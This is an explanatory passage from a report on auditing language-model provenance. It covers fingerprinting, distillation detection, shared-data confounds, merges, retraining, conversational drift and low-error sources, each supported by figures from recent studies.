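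Access to a model's activations doesn't always help identify related models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared activations across the seven model families in Stemma's benchmark. The pretrained Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its instruction-tuned version (0.674).

An auditor can recognise this problem when several relatives score high with small gaps between them. The auditor should then test every available relative and claim only that the suspect belongs to the family. Comparing weights can give a more specific answer. The method in *modelDNA* (2026) identified the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 derived models in its trial. The method in *Witness Overlap* (2026) also finds which of two models came first, using other models as reference points. It got the direction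 right for all 65 parent–child links in a trial with quantised children.

### Models trained on another model's answers

A developer can copy a model without taking its weights by training a different model on its answers. Stemma's benchmark doesn't cover this case, because its "distilled" models all started from their own family's weights. Testing it would require a model that started from unrelated weights and learned only from the source's answers, and nobody appears to have tried Stemma on one.

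Wu and colleagues tested directly for a teacher's influence. They sent their 250 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, drew 24 first tokens for each, and checked how often 13 smaller chat models preferred the same token. The Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, the model it started from. The difference, about 25 prompts, apparently came from training on R1's output. But this is only one teacher-student pair, and the comparison used DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, instead of R1 itself.

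A tester also couldn't use a simple agreement threshold on the 13 models. Qwen3-14B, which isn't one of DeepSeek's distilled models, agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 86% of prompts, more than any of the distilled models did. As a group, the distilled models were not significantly closer to DeepSeek-V3 than the others were (p = 0.13). The useful comparison was between each distilled model and its starting model, which an outside auditor may not know.

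Shared unusual mistakes might be a more distinctive sign of derivation than shared ordinary answers. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies classifiers that physicists use to sort jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 pairings, students trained with a teacher repeated more of its mistakes than the same students trained alone. This supports the idea for classifiers, but not yet for chat models that learn from written text.

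*ErrOPD* (2026) examines when language models pick up a teacher's errors through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and training pulls its choices towards the teacher's probabilities. Students that already made an error in at least 0.11% of their samples soon made it at least half as often as the teacher, but a student that never made it did not pick it up. If the same holds for exam questions, a student could learn the source's odd answers wherever it already chose them occasionally. The result may not hold for a rival with access only to a chat service, which would have to train on finished replies.

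A different kind of test, DistillTrace from *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), may suit this case better. It has the suspect write replies and measures the probability the teacher assigns to them. It does the same with replies from reference models, because some text is easy for any model to predict. If the teacher gives the suspect's words an average log-probability of −0.9 and the references' words −1.3, the difference is +0.4. A statistical test then checks whether the differences are positive more often, and by larger amounts, than chance would produce. DistillTrace needs the teacher's probabilities but only text from the suspect, the same access Stemma assumes.

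Developers can also mark the text their model produces, so that a student trained on it picks up a detectable bias. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) gives a p-value for the presence of such a mark, with a proven upper bound on the false-positive rate. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), students trained on marked text did about as well at mathematics as students trained on unmarked text, so a copier would lose little by using marked text. Marking doesn't help with text collected before it began.

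### Independent models with the same data or purpose

The Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applied Nikolić and colleagues' test to the two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The p-value was about 0.00001, so the test would have falsely indicated that one model derived from the other. The prompts were Pile passages that both models had probably seen in training, so ordinary prompts might produce a weaker false alarm.

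Wu and colleagues found a similar effect across a wider range of models. Their corrected score subtracts the overlap that remains when the two models answer different prompts.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average similarity | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its known base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
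| No known link | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The first two rows come from only three pairs each, but other comparisons support the same conclusion. Pythia models resembled models that other organisations trained on the Pile, including RWKV, whose design is quite different. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, trained separately on overlapping web text, scored 0.40, about the same as the average for a fine-tuned model and its base.

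Wu and colleagues conclude that if inheritance and shared data can produce the same behaviour, no score computed from behaviour can tell them apart. This is true by definition, so the practical question is how often they do produce the same behaviour. Stemma uses unusual, firm mistakes, which should make coincidental matches rarer, but its benchmark contains no pair of models known to share all their training data. The Pythia pair would be a natural test if models that old can give readable answers to exam questions.

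As with models that share a speciality, the remedy is to include controls trained on similar data. If none exist, the auditor should say so, because the result then can't rule out shared data as the explanation.

### Merged models

The benchmark's seven merged models, each paired with its family's two sources, account for 14 of the 98 related pairs. Stemma missed 12 related pairs in total, so going by its overall rate, it could have caught anywhere from 2 to all 14 of the merge pairs. Zeng and colleagues left merges with several possible parents out of BReF's benchmark. In Xu and Sheng's activation-based trial, the correct family's lead over the wrong ones was smaller for merges than for any other kind of modification.

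Merging combines weights position by position, so the source models usually have the same architecture and often descend from one pretrained model. A test for descent from that pretrained model may well succeed, because the merge inherits from it through every source model. It is much harder to show that one particular fine-tuned model was part of the merge. Suppose a company sells a fine-tuned Qwen model and suspects that a rival merged it with another Qwen model. Most of the 40 mistakes in the company's fingerprint may come from the original Qwen, and the rival's model would repeat those even if the company's model had not been used.

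The company could rebuild its fingerprint with the original Qwen as the background model, which would remove most mistakes that its own model shares with Qwen. Removing shared mistakes is usually an error in provenance testing, but here the aim is to find what the company's own training added. The filtering may leave few questions, and nobody appears to have tried this approach.

The problem is much easier with access to the weights. Common merging methods make each block of the merged weights close to a weighted sum of the parents' blocks, so an examiner can solve for the proportions. For one merge with a published recipe, *modelDNA* reports recovering the proportions to within 0.011. *Witness Overlap* usually identified a merge as a descendant of its family's root, but did not identify its parents.

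### Heavy retraining

In Wu and colleagues' trial, instruction tuning left much of a model's behaviour intact. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 for similarity, and those of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.76. DeepSeek's retraining on R1's output changed its models much more. Its Llama model and its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.29 and 0.31 against the models they started from. Both scores are below the 0.40 between GPT-2 and OPT, neither of which descends from the other. DeepSeek's largest Qwen model changed less, scoring 0.57.

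A threshold strict enough to treat GPT-2 and OPT as unrelated would miss DeepSeek's Llama model. But that model's true base ranked second among the 33 candidates, behind only the base's instruction-tuned version. The best candidate from any other lineage scored 0.24. A heavily retrained descendant may therefore stand out from well-matched controls even when its score is low.

In a Stemma test, such a suspect would give readable answers and score low, as an innocent model does. The auditor can build fingerprints from several members of the source's family, because a later version may be closer to the suspect than the original is. If the suspect scores no higher than the controls on any of them, the auditor has no evidence of descent, but descent is still possible.

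### Long conversations before the questions

A model's answers can also change with what came earlier in the conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers that may secretly replace an advertised model with a cheaper one. One check compares a service's answers to requests such as "pick a random digit" with the genuine model's usual answers. Tian used fresh conversations to set how much difference the check allows, then put the same requests to nine genuine models in the middle of longer conversations. The check wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of the longer conversations and Gemma-3-27B in all of them. Gemma's most common digit had changed from 3 (94% of answers) to 7 (77%).

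Drift in a model's answers over a long conversation can lead to a false accusation against a reseller. In a provenance test, the same drift would probably lower a true descendant's agreement with its source and cause a miss. Answers to exam questions may drift less, since questions about obscure facts did better in Tian's study. Even so, a test using those questions wrongly flagged Gemma in 25% of long sessions when its limits were set from fresh conversations.

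Putting each query in a fresh conversation avoids the drift. If the service keeps a memory of earlier chats that the tester can't clear, the source and the controls should receive the same history. Tian's own remedy also uses a shared history. At each of four turns, the auditor sends the full conversation to the genuine model four times and ranks the reseller's reply among the four answers. This wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of the substitutes, at a cost of about $0.45 per audit of Sonnet. A provenance tester couldn't use the ranking as it stands, because it is designed for honest services that run exactly the same model, and even a true descendant may answer differently from its source.

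### Sources that make few mistakes

The more accurate the source, the fewer wrong answers Stemma has from which to choose its 40 probes.

| Source's accuracy | Wrong answers among 3,000 questions | Share that must pass the filters to leave 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 900 | 4% |
| 90% | 300 | 13% |
| 97% | 90 | 44% |

Faulty answer keys worsen the problem in the last row. If 2% of the keys are wrong, that is 60 questions. A source that answers all 60 correctly would be marked wrong on them, leaving only 30 real mistakes among its 90, too few to fill the fingerprint. The test might then run short of probes or fill up with questions that other strong models answer identically. The models in Stemma's benchmark are all fairly small, so its results are weak evidence about sources this accurate.

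Besides harder questions, a larger pool would help, since a source with 97% accuracy would get 300 of 10,000 questions wrong, as many as a source with 90% accuracy gets wrong now. Testers can also create unusual answers, as in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*. The method picks an option that the source is unlikely to choose and searches for extra text that makes the source choose it. It keeps a probe only if the log-odds of that option are below −Γ without the added text and above Γ with it. With Γ = 2, the option's probability has to rise from at most 12% to at least 88%. The tester then counts how often the suspect also switches to that option.

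The method's AUC averaged 0.986 over four model families and was perfect for three, so it was about 0.944 for the fourth. ZeroPrint averaged 0.913 in the same trial, well above its overall scores in the other comparisons, so these pairs were probably easier than Stemma's. Testers should also limit how strongly they push the source towards the chosen option, because very strong additions begin to move unrelated models too.

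### What a positive result can support

Tests based on text replies generally assume that the operator hasn't altered the suspect model to avoid detection, and keeping the probes private makes that assumption safer.

Zhang and colleagues describe a Stemma score as statistical evidence of a possible relationship, to be read alongside model documentation, licences and development records. If the suspect scores clearly higher than well-chosen controls, the auditor has good reason to ask its developer for those records. *modelDNA* reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parentage, so the records may not exist. In that case, the two sides could let an independent examiner compare the weights in confidence. Even a confirmed match would not show whether the developer had permission. A correct test of Cursor's Composer 2 would have linked it to Kimi, but only Cursor's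 contract with Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could show that Moonshot had agreed to the use of its model.
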